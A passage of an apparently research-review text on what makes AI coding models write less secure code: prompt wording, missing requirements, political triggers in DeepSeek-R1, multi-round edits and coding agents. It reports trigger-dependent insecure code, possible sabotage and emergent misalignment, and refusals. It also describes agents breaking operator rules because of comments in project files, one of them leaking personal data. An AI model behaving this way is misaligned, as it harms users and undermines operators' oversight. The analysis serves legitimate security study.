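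In one of the Chrome tasks, for example, the request described an authentication tool, but the accompanying configuration file also listed permission to download files. GPT-4o wrote download functions without proper checks in two of its attempts.

CWE-BENCH-PYTHON would mostly miss this effect. Each task is to write one function, which is scored against a checklist for one weakness, so flaws elsewhere in a longer program don't count. By contrast, the Chrome analyser counted any dangerous data flow anywhere in the extension.

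Based on a single example, details about security seem to help more than details about features. For an extension that handled login cookies, Liu and colleagues gave the model explicit requirements, such as checking the source of messages. Its code then listened only for messages from within the extension, where earlier code had accepted them from outside.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a larger experiment, compared 400 web applications and reported about a third fewer security findings when the request included a paragraph of security requirements. The reduction was roughly 40% for simpler applications and 26% to 30% for more complex ones. The results suggest that security requirements can also add weaknesses. The coding tools built the required protections as new features with additional outside libraries, and a scanner reported known flaws in those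 libraries.

### Whether a deletion can be framing

Framing does not change S, the set of programs that satisfy the request. Deleting words from the request leaves S unchanged only if those words ruled out no programs. Suppose the shop's developer starts with "Please write a function that returns an order, with its items sorted by price, if it belongs to the logged-in customer".

| Words deleted | Effect on S | What a rise in insecure code would mean |
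|---|---|---|
| "Please" | None | The wording affected security |
| "with its items sorted by price" | S now includes programs with any order of items | The model reacted to a detail unrelated to security |
| "if it belongs to the logged-in customer" | S now includes programs outside K, which show anyone's order | The model did not supply a requirement that the request no longer stated |

Only the first deletion changes the framing. The last one makes an explicit security requirement implicit, so one would expect more insecure code even from a model unaffected by tone. The result is still useful because real users routinely leave out such requirements. But it measures how often the model meets a requirement that the prompt leaves unstated, and isn't evidence that models are sensitive to phrasing.

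The experiments on incomplete requests mix these cases. Cicalese and colleagues delete anything from single words to whole clauses, and the grammatical label of a deletion doesn't show whether it removed a condition. Moving from L0 to L3 usually enlarges S, but S may be empty if an L3 request contradicts itself. A grader who marks an answer to such a request as working has chosen which of the conflicting requirements to ignore.

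Ma and colleagues found that 66% of answers to ambiguous requests were vulnerable. One such request asked for a login service without saying how to protect passwords. In the same experiment, 52% of answers to requests that conflicted with secure practice were vulnerable, but the tasks were different. The experiment compared each ambiguous request only with a version containing security guidance. It had no version that gave full functional details without that guidance, so the 66% doesn't show how much of the risk came from the ambiguity.

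### Separating brevity, informality and missing constraints

A short request can be complete, since the function name, its inputs and "return None unless the customer owns the order" fit on one line. The invented L3 example is long but omits the ownership condition. Researchers could therefore vary completeness, length and formality independently, which would give eight versions of each task. Writing each version with and without a deadline would give 16 and separate the effect of pressure from those of the other three factors.

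Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. CWE-BENCH-PYTHON holds length constant but changes completeness and the user's expertise together, and the imagined novice may also contradict himself. Tessa and colleagues' student-style questions had to be both simple and brief, so tone and length changed together. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) describes a pre-registered experiment in which five models do the same tasks with and without a set specification. The experiment is designed to separate the effect of a specification from that of a general security instruction.

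The incomplete versions need a further control that keeps the ownership condition but removes an equally long detail about sorting. If this reduces security as much as removing the ownership condition does, the model may be reacting to any missing detail. Every version should also state that customers will use the function on a public website, so that graders know what counts as secure.

To find out whether a deadline does more harm when details are missing, researchers have to compare its effect on complete requests with its effect on incomplete ones. This takes roughly twice as many tasks as measuring either effect alone. Researchers could take typical gaps and phrases from real conversations, such as those in the WildChat collection that *WildCode Revisited* (2025) uses, and then add or remove one element at a time.

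A model may also respond to an incomplete request by asking who is allowed to see the orders. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* recommends that model developers encourage such questions, but its single-answer design could not reward them. An experiment should count these questions separately from code and let a simulated user answer them, because a hurried user who ignores the question may still end up with an insecure program.

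## Details that have nothing to do with the task

A request can also include details irrelevant to the task. The shop's developer might mention that the shop is in Tibet, or that this is a first job. Neither detail rules out any version of the order lookup, so both are framing, but unlike a threat, they don't push the model towards anything. If such details change the insecure output rate, some people get less secure code because of who they are or who they work for, and they have no obvious way to notice.

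### A control system in Tibet

The best-known evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security software company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers ran the model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

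The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They kept each task the same but added a modifier to the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The modifier could name a type of organisation, such as a financial institution, and a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". These gave 108 combinations, including one with no modifier. Another 13 modifiers each named a real organisation, including CrowdStrike. The model answered each task five times under each of the 121 configurations, which gave 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in total. An LLM judge scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

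CrowdStrike published two of the rates in the next table. The other two come from an earlier Washington Post report on the experiment, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*.

| Who the code is for, according to the system prompt | Answers with flaws |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
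| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

CrowdStrike's introduction states that politically sensitive topics make severe vulnerabilities more likely "by up to 50%". This is a relative increase, rounded up from about 43%. The rate rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points.

Part of that rise came from mentioning an industrial control system, which runs machinery such as pumps and power stations. Mentioning one without any place gave a rate of 22.8%. If both reports scored the answers in the same way, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points. That is the difference between 57 and 68 flawed programs in 250 answers, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26).

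### Testing the argument

CrowdStrike's argument has three premises:

1. The modifiers are irrelevant to the coding tasks.
2. If a model has no biases that affect security, irrelevant modifiers will not change how secure its code is.
3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code with some of the modifiers.

If all three are true, DeepSeek-R1 has biases that affect the security of its code.

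Some of the modifiers are relevant to the task. A shop's location doesn't affect whether its order lookup needs a parameterised query, but "for an industrial control system" could reasonably change a program, because such systems often run on old or limited hardware and a fault can injure someone. "In a highly sensitive environment" is close to a request for more security. A sensible response to these relevant modifiers would be safer code, so their relevance doesn't explain why the model wrote insecure code more often. But because the type of system can matter, the fair comparison for a prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet is a prompt about one elsewhere.

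An irrelevant modifier could affect even a model with no political bias. A Slashdot commenter suggested that a reasoning model might waste effort working out why Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, would need a to-do list, and that mentioning the Monty Python film crew might distract it just as much. CrowdStrike's list contains no modifier that is equally odd but politically neutral. The company also tested Western models, but it published their insecure output rates only for requests without modifiers, so readers can't tell whether modifiers changed those rates too.

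A follow-up test did have a neutral comparison. CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, using several sensitive terms at once. Every version had severe flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page without logging in, and 35% of the versions stored passwords with insecure hashing or none. Websites for a football fan club had flaws that were "by no means as severe", but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of each website it generated or how often the fan club's sites had flaws.

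The claim that the code became significantly less secure is the hardest to check, because CrowdStrike doesn't report which statistical test it used or any correction for the number of comparisons. With 250 answers per configuration, 19% and 27.2% correspond to about 48 and 68 flawed programs. A simple test that ignores the pairing of tasks gives p ≈ 0.03. But with 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, about six would reach the usual 5% threshold even if no modifier had any effect. A strict correction would require p below 0.0004. A paired test might give a p-value closer to that, but it needs results for each task, which CrowdStrike has not published.

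Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking for a related reason. CrowdStrike gives the rate for one very specific scenario, and he assumes the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the other Tibet configurations were less striking.

The experiment may still contain much stronger evidence than this example. It has 3,000 answers for each place or group, spread across 12 contexts. In a sample that large, a rise of only three points would be hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike may have pooled the answers across contexts, since it reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It also found the same pattern, often in a stronger form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers. The same pattern is less likely to appear twice by chance, although the smaller model could have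 inherited R1's quirks through its training.

### What the judge counted

To check the LLM judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so it misjudged about 8 of the 85. Its F1 score was 0.89. F1 combines the share of programs it flagged that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs it caught.

If F1 has its usual meaning, these two figures imply that the judge correctly flagged between 31 and 34 programs and that the human scorer considered between 31 and 42 of the 85 vulnerable. That is at least 36%, nearly twice the 19% baseline. The sample may have included many answers from weaker models, or the check may have used a lower cut-off for "vulnerable" than the published rates did.

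CrowdStrike doesn't state the cut-off it used, and the 1-to-5 scale allows several. It describes the 19% as "vulnerable code" and the 27.2% as code with "severe vulnerabilities". These are probably the same category, since CrowdStrike calculates its increase of almost 50% from the two figures. If they were different categories, the figures would not be comparable.

It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike hid the modifier from the judge, which might mark the same flaw more harshly if told the code was for a power station. Even if the modifier was hidden, the model could have repeated the detail in its answer, as it did when it titled one of the Uyghur websites "Uyghurs Unchained". The judge's eight errors don't show whether it was equally accurate with and without modifiers, and 85 answers spread over so many configurations are too few to tell.

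The scores may also combine security flaws with other coding failures. In CrowdStrike's main example, the model wrote a safe PayPal payment handler when the system prompt named no customer. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet, the model put passwords or keys directly in the code, read the user's data unsafely and wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". The second program was also invalid PHP and would not have run. CrowdStrike reports no functional tests, so part of the effect could be a general drop in code quality.

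### Refusals

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost never did. The Washington Post reported that R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, which Western models also reject. Sometimes R1's reasoning included a plan for the whole program, a note that Falun Gong was sensitive and a decision to concentrate on the technical question, but its answer was only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike ran the model without external filters, so the refusal must come from the model itself, and CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

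The refusals are the clearest sign that R1 treats such groups differently. But a refusal doesn't give the user insecure code, and the user can see it and go elsewhere.

Refusals also make the rate of insecure output harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people request code for Falun Gong, the model refuses 45 of them, and 15 of the 55 programs it writes are insecure. The insecure programs are 27% of the programs written but 15% of the requests. Counting refusals as secure answers would make Falun Gong appear to get safer code than a user who mentions no group.

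CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it handled refusals. The 42.1% figure for the Islamic State probably leaves them out, because no whole number of programs out of 250 gives that percentage. If so, the figure may be based on only about 100 programs. The model may also have refused some kinds of task more often than others, in which case the remaining tasks could be riskier than the full set of 50.

### Attempts to repeat the result

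According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, DeepSeek had not replied to the Washington Post's request for comment when the first figures appeared in September 2025. On LessWrong, an online forum, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four independent tests:

- An LLM judge scored code from 1 to 5 for two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five answers per task.
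- The judge instead answered a yes-or-no question about one specific flaw, such as SQL injection.
- The model solved contest puzzles and repaired software with the triggers in place, to see whether its general ability declined.
- A static analyser checked code for 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that CrowdStrike helped to create.

None of them showed a noticeable difference. In the repair tasks, the model worked normally for an invented company that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

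This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per condition, an experiment would detect a true rise from 19% to 27.2% only just over a quarter of the time. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and that no security specialist had input on the tasks or the judge's instructions.

The high rate of vulnerable control answers is more surprising than the missing effect. In one of the tests, the judge rated about 85% of them vulnerable (a score of 3 or above), while CrowdStrike's figure for the same model was 19%. Another forum user suspected a grading fault, read the answers and agreed with the judge. Different tasks and cut-offs can evidently change the rate by far more than any modifier, and a rate that starts at 85% has little room to rise.

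### Later models and a different trigger

In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen, a contractor to the US government, published a similar test. The technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code?* describes testing five newer models, four Chinese and one American, with 27 system prompts modelled on CrowdStrike's. The headline result compares code for a US federal agency with code for no named customer. The vulnerability score for the agency's code was 130% higher with Qwen3-Coder, 20% higher with MiniMax M2.5 and 5% higher with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's score stayed flat, and the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did no worse for the agency.

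These results conflict with CrowdStrike's on how Chinese models treat Americans. Tom's Hardware reports that in CrowdStrike's experiment, projects for American customers got the most secure code. But the two studies tested different models, and the reported rise for DeepSeek's newer model is tiny.

The data are also limited. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the gap to refusals. Five models, eight tasks and 27 system prompts make 1,080 combinations in English alone, so there was less than one scored answer per combination on average. The appendix gives percentage changes without the underlying scores or any measure of uncertainty, and a rise of 130% can be small if the starting score is low. Booz Allen included neutral customers, such as a local restaurant and a hobby photographer, but doesn't report their results. Without those results,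 readers can't tell whether naming any customer would have had the same effect.

Booz Allen's test of refusals has a better control. It paired requests for tools to use against Chinese targets with the same requests about Russia, which separates reluctance about China from reluctance about military or police work in general. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russian one. But no average in its chart of refusals on China-related tasks is above 80%, so "in all cases" must be an exaggeration.

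CrowdStrike sells security products and Booz Allen advises government, so both publishers benefit if customers worry about Chinese models. That is a good reason to want the full data, though it doesn't make their findings false.

### Emergent misalignment and its rivals

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests the effect might be an instance of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task unexpectedly makes it behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which they trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a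 legitimate reason, such as a security class.

Under this hypothesis, DeepSeek may have trained R1 to give approved answers on politics because Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". R1 may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may make it behave badly in general when those words appear, including when it writes code.

CrowdStrike's account has political opinions leading to insecure code, the reverse of the original finding, in which Betley and colleagues started with insecure code and got hostile opinions. R1's bad behaviour would also have to appear only when the prompt contains certain words. Betley and colleagues did produce misbehaviour that depended on a trigger, but only by training the model to write insecure code when the trigger was present. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek did anything similar.

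The Washington Post's sources offered other explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging code on government orders, or the model might have been trained on few good programs from Tibet and many from the United States. The simplest alternative is that R1 was trained on a great deal of text condemning these groups and therefore produces bad code when they come up, without any special political training. The Islamic State result fits this explanation well, because text from almost every country condemns that group, and the reported rate was much higher than for Tibet.

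Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too little good code from the region | Code for other places with few programmers, such as Bhutan, is also less secure |
| General negative associations | Code for groups that China doesn't mind but most writers condemn is also less secure |
| Distraction by an odd detail | Code for a Monty Python fan club is also less secure |
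| Emergent misalignment from political training | The effect is absent before that training, and the same words also cause bad behaviour outside programming |

Deliberate sabotage is harder to test from outside, because a developer could choose any trigger.

Researchers could also test for a political cause by changing the model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in DeepSeek-R1 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government, and a similar one in Qwen3. The researchers strengthened and weakened these patterns while the models answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, then had another model rate how closely each answer followed the government's position. They did not test code. If weakening the pattern made R1's code for Tibet as secure as its code for an unnamed customer, politics would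 be a likely cause. If it changed the political answers but not the code, distraction or poor training data would become more plausible.

### When the detail describes the developer

CrowdStrike's modifiers describe a customer. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the developer's own background matters. They told the model that it was assisting one of 18 developers, described by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience (one year or seven). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attempted the 1,055 LiveCodeBench puzzles once for each developer and once with a neutral prompt.

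The descriptions plainly affected what the models wrote. Gemini used greetings such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in 65.6% of its outputs, and about a third contained text in the developer's native language. Gemini's accuracy fell from 67.6% of puzzles solved with the neutral prompt to an average of 66.0% with a described developer, while GPT-OSS's rose by between 3.4% and 5.7%. For Gemini, only one of the 18 differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

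Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security. For GPT-OSS, the static analyser Bandit reported between 34 and 71 issues, depending on which developer the prompt described, compared with 48 for the neutral prompt. These counts are small enough that chance could explain the spread. If each issue arose independently, the gap between 48 and 71 would have a p-value of about 0.04, and 18 comparisons would produce about one result like that by chance. The lowest count is also below the neutral one, so the descriptions didn't consistently make the code worse.

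The researchers had compared five ways of presenting the description and chosen the one the models echoed most. This makes the null result a little more convincing, since a subtler mention would probably have had less effect. But the study used the same contest puzzles as Deaconu and colleagues' experiment, so it could also have missed an effect on ordinary software.

It also does not contradict CrowdStrike. Gupta and colleagues chose the three nationalities partly because team members could read the languages and recognise the cultural references. None of the 18 descriptions mentions a banned movement or a disputed territory.

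## Requests repeated over many rounds

Developers rarely stop after one request. A developer who asked for an order lookup may next want it to run faster, then want a date filter, then tidier code, and the model edits its earlier code each time. Each edit can remove a safeguard, and a flaw that nobody notices stays in the code for the next round. An effect on security that is too small to detect in a single answer could therefore matter after ten, depending on how often later rounds fix the flaws.

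### How a small chance adds up

Suppose each round has a chance p of making a secure program insecure, and no round ever repairs a flaw. The chance that the program is insecure after n rounds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose each round also has a chance r of repairing an insecure program. If the program starts out secure, the formula becomes:

p / (p + r) × (1 − (1 − p − r)ⁿ)

The table uses p = 5% and, in the last column, r = 20%.

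| Rounds | Insecure, no repair | Insecure, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |

Every program eventually becomes insecure if flaws are never repaired, but with repair the share of insecure programs levels off at p / (p + r), here 20%, where new flaws and repairs balance.

If pressure raises p from 5% to 7%, a single-round experiment would need thousands of answers to detect the difference. After ten rounds without repair, 51.6% of programs would be insecure instead of 40.1%, a difference of 11.5 points. With repair, the rate would be 24.8% instead of 18.9%.

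The result also depends on how many programs are insecure at the start. If 30% are, the same p and r lower the rate to 20.6% after ten rounds. An experiment that starts with only secure programs will show that repeated editing makes code worse, even if the same editing would improve a typical mixture of programs.

### Flaws that spread and flaws that return

The calculation assumes that p stays the same, but a flaw already in the code can make the next one more likely. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked coding agents to write it again. Each project had two versions, which differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across 20 pairs and five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower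 when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that this could create a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for later ones. They tested only one step of this cycle, on projects chosen because they contained closely similar code. When the insecure code belonged to separate web applications in the same project, the share of programs that both worked and were secure was only 3.4 points lower than when there were no other applications.

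Fixing a flaw may not make agents much less likely to repeat that type of flaw either. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) showed three coding agents the security tests that their working but insecure code had failed. The agents fixed the flaw in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, however, they introduced the same type of weakness in 26.7% of later attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never fixed one.

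Keeping the repair in the conversation lowered the rate from 36.7% to 13.9% on variants of the same task, but made no clear difference on different tasks with the same type of weakness (20.0% with the earlier repair, 18.3% without it). All three agents ran on Qwen3.6, so other models may retain more. The 85.7% repair rate also depends on someone supplying a failing security test, and a developer who asks only for the next feature doesn't supply one.

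### Ten rounds of improvement

The best-known experiment on repeated requests comes from *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). It started with C and Java programs that had no known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised them over ten rounds, each time working from the previous version. The four prompting strategies were to request more efficient code, new features, better security, or improvement of no specified kind.

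Averaged over the strategies, the programs had 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the early rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the late rounds. The increase slowed from 2.6 between the early and middle rounds to 1.5 between the middle and late rounds. The calculation with repair predicts slowing growth from a clean start, but the model might also have run out of new places to make mistakes.

The averages are a better guide than the abstract's figure of a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The results section doesn't contain that figure, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so the comparison must start at some later round.

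*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 24 Python and Java programs. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four strategies, which gave 96 sequences of revisions. In 43.7% of the sequences, the static analyser Semgrep reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

| What each round asked for | Sequences that ended with more vulnerabilities | Average lines changed |
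|---|---|---|
| New features | 52.8% | 79.6 |
| An unspecified improvement | 44.5% | 60.5 |
| Better performance | 38.2% | 40.6 |
| Better security | 28.6% | 36.4 |

Requests for better performance, which can also lead a model to drop a safeguard in a single answer, did less harm here than requests for new features. But the figures are rough. The four percentages average 41.0% rather than 43.7%, and none of them corresponds to a whole number of sequences out of 24.

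The measure also counts any increase, however minor. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. 10.5% of sequences ended worse for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Over ten rounds of editing, the average number of severe vulnerabilities per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano. It fell by 0.01 for Claude and 0.13 for DeepSeek, because improvements in some programs outweighed the damage to others.

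The accumulation formula overestimates the risk in these data. GPT-5-Nano added severe vulnerabilities in 3.1% of individual rounds. Assuming no repair and evenly spread risk, the formula predicts that about 27% of sequences would end worse than they began, but only 10.5% did. For DeepSeek, it predicts 29%, but the observed figure was 4.2%. Either later rounds removed many of the flaws, or the same few programs got worse repeatedly.

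An analyser can miss some kinds of damage. In one sequence, the model responded to a request to simplify the code by deleting a function that checked users' input before it reached a database. The queries were still parameterised, so SQL injection was still impossible and Semgrep reported nothing. But the program had lost a second safeguard, so a later edit that introduced string concatenation into the queries would do more harm than before. In another sequence, the model responded to a request for better performance by making the code discard error messages.

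Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 look for such losses in GPT-5-Nano's programs. In 12.5% of sequences, it found more security problems at the end than at the start. When the researchers rejected every change that triggered a new Semgrep warning, Semgrep's count never rose, but Claude found that security declined in 20.8% of sequences. The researchers suggest that passing the scan encourages the model to attempt larger changes. But even if Claude reviewed all 96 sequences both with and without this rule, the difference is 20 sequences against 12, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

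### Longer code and the missing control

Programs usually grow as a model revises them, and more code means more places for a flaw. In the 2025 experiment, the complexity of the code correlated with its number of vulnerabilities at 0.64, so differences in complexity could account for about 41% of the variation in vulnerabilities. The number of rounds still predicted vulnerabilities after the analysis controlled for complexity. Growth therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though complexity is an imperfect measure of a program's opportunities for error.

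Within each strategy, Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of code changed and whether a sequence got worse, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.16. Across strategies, though, the ranking by lines changed matches the ranking by damage done, with new features highest on both and security requests lowest. The type of request may therefore matter mainly because some requests make the model rewrite more code.

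Neither experiment included a control in which the model returned the program unchanged or made a neutral edit, such as renaming variables, for ten rounds. The security strategy can't serve as that control, because it also calls for substantial changes. The rise could therefore come from the requested improvements or simply from having a model rewrite a file ten times.

Random variation makes this control more important. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of software built by coding agents, made each request three times on the same code. The three attempts produced both secure and insecure results in 22% of 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a test configuration. With this much variation, some secure programs will become insecure even without pressure.

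The 2025 paper recommends allowing at most three rounds in a row before a person reviews the code. Stopping early is consistent with the results, since the average number of vulnerabilities per program more than doubled between the early and middle rounds. But the averages don't show that three rounds is a threshold, and the programs already had about two vulnerabilities each in the early rounds.

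### Several requests in one conversation

The multi-turn benchmark by Rawal and colleagues provides some of the missing comparisons. It includes separate conversations in which the user adds functions, changes the instructions, or asks for tidier code (refactoring). Each conversation takes three messages to reach the same task as the single request. The table gives the secure-and-functional rate, then the share of working programs that were insecure.

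| Requests | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 51.9%; 19.7% | 51.4%; 17.5% | 48.1%; 17.6% |
| Functions added in stages | 30.8%; 32.3% | 34.9%; 25.4% | 30.9%; 28.3% |
| Instructions changed | 41.7%; 24.5% | 40.0%; 26.1% | 36.4%; 24.3% |
| Code refactored | 47.7%; 18.9% | 44.3%; 19.2% | 42.0%; 20.2% |

Refactoring is the closest of these requests to a neutral edit, since it changes a program's structure but not what it does. It hardly changed the share of working programs that were insecure, which fell by about one percentage point for Claude and rose by two to three for the other two models. Extra rounds alone therefore don't cause a large decline in security, at least when there are only three. Security declined more when the task changed during the conversation.

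Rawal and colleagues also tested whether the length of the conversation caused the drop in secure, functional code. They put two unrelated coding tasks before the real one, which made the input longer than in the ordinary conversations. OpenAI's o4-mini produced secure and functional code 58% of the time, about the same as its 56.8% for a single request. The rate was 38.7% when the earlier messages built up to the same function.

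Another test combined the three related messages into one long request. The model scored 51.8%, so about 5 of the 18 points it lost came from the longer instructions and 13 from working through them in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern.

These are good controls, but the secure-and-functional rate doesn't separate insecure code from broken code, and the scoring may have caused some of the failures. In the conversations that added functions, the researchers combined the code from all three answers before testing it, so code left over from an earlier answer could have broken a later one.

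Broken code also accumulates in tasks unrelated to security. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend their own work over two to ten stages, success fell from 62.7% at the first stage to 28.5% for the whole feature. Success could fall this way even if the agents performed equally well at every stage. If each stage had an independent 62.7% chance of success, 39% of two-stage features and 25% of three-stage features would work throughout.

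Many coding tools have the model return only the changed lines instead of the whole program. When Rawal and colleagues used this format in the conversations with changed instructions, the share of working programs that were insecure rose in all six models they tested, including from about 23% to 34% for o4-mini. A model that rewrites the whole program may have more opportunity to replace an earlier flaw, though the paper didn't test this explanation.

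A small trial with longer conversations used 50 tasks that added functions in stages.

| Secure-and-functional rate | One request | 3 messages | 5 messages | 7 messages | 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54% | 48% | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 50% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 36% | 36% | 34% | 32% |

For Gemini and DeepSeek, most of the loss came within the first three messages. A single task accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. These results don't suggest that damage accelerates, and neither does the slowing growth in the ten-round experiment.

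### Comments against a standing instruction

In all of these experiments, the user's requests changed the code. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents with a rule in the system prompt and comments in the project's files that argued against it. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 coding requests in random order. The researchers ran every version of the experiment ten times and recorded at each step whether the agent broke the rule. They call a rise in violations "goal drift".

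Each rule favoured one value over another, and the researchers also tested its reverse:

| Conflict | Rule favouring the first value | Rule favouring the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before sensitive operations |
| Convenience and security | Put test passwords in the code | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Usefulness of data and privacy | Pass on users' data unaltered | Anonymise the data |

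The pressure ranged from a colleague's informal suggestions, to a security reviewer's criticism, to warnings about legal action or regulators. Every rule was also tested without hostile comments.

"Asymmetric" means that the agents drifted much more readily in one direction, usually towards security. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in 100% of runs by the ninth step. An LLM judge that looked only for deliberate violations found none at the start, but found them in 100% of runs by that step. Haiku and Grok rarely broke the rules in this conflict, apart from one Grok run with a violation at every step.

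When the rule required passwords in the code, GPT-5 mini and Haiku broke it more often as the 12 steps went on. When the rule prohibited them and the comments favored convenience, all three models drifted little. Most of the drift therefore made the code safer, but it also involved agents disobeying their operator because of text in a file.

Grok was the exception on privacy. It had a rule to anonymise users' data, but when comments argued for more useful data, it sometimes passed on names and contact details and said it was doing so. An explicit protective rule can therefore fail under this kind of pressure.

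Some of the other violations may have been mistakes. A program counted as breaking the password rule if the required passwords were missing, so an agent that forgot them scored the same as one that objected to them. GPT-5 mini and Grok also drifted from this rule without hostile comments, but the judge didn't find deliberate violations in those cases.

Models resisted convenience in Saebo and colleagues' study, but in Li and colleagues' study they often dropped safeguards after a request for simpler or faster code. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues' requests left the security requirement implicit, whereas Saebo and colleagues wrote it into the system prompt as a mandatory rule and, for the login check, repeated it in examples for 12 parts of the program. The pressure in Saebo and colleagues' study also came from comments in the files instead of the user's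 request. Models may follow an explicit rule over many steps even if they drop an unstated one after a single request.

The experiment can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more pressure, because the agent saw more hostile comments as it went on. Its own earlier violations also stayed in the conversation and could have served as examples. Ten runs are too few to rule out modest drift away from security. If the true violation rate at some step were 20%, there would be about a one in nine chance that all ten runs followed the rule.

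## Coding agents and other deployment conditions

In most of the experiments on tone, missing details and irrelevant context, researchers sent one request directly to a model and scored the answer. The shop's developer may instead type "I need this before the demo at three" into a coding agent, which reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. A framing effect found with single prompts predicts the effect in a coding agent only if its size is similar across deployment conditions, the settings in which people use the model.

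### What surrounds the request

Each thing that a product or project adds to the request could make a deadline more or less harmful.

| Addition | How it could change the effect of a deadline |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | A standing rule requiring parameterised queries makes the security requirement explicit, so a deadline may not displace it |
| The product around the model | Software that rewrites the request or reviews the answer may dilute the developer's wording |
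| Repository context | An agent that copies the nearest existing query will write the same code with or without a deadline |
| Tools | An agent can look up how the project handles its database, but it can also switch off a safeguard to finish sooner |
| Tests | Functional tests let an injectable query through, while security tests could catch it whatever the wording |
| Number of steps | The deadline may be one sentence among thousands of lines by the time the agent writes the query, or it may lead the agent to skip a final check |

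Some of these can matter a great deal without any pressure, as Sun and colleagues' results on insecure code elsewhere in a project showed.

Deaconu and colleagues' null result on repairs to real projects doesn't show that framing effects fade in realistic work. Even with a clear result on contest puzzles and an unclear one on repairs, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly to show that the settings differ.

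### The same model with and without its product

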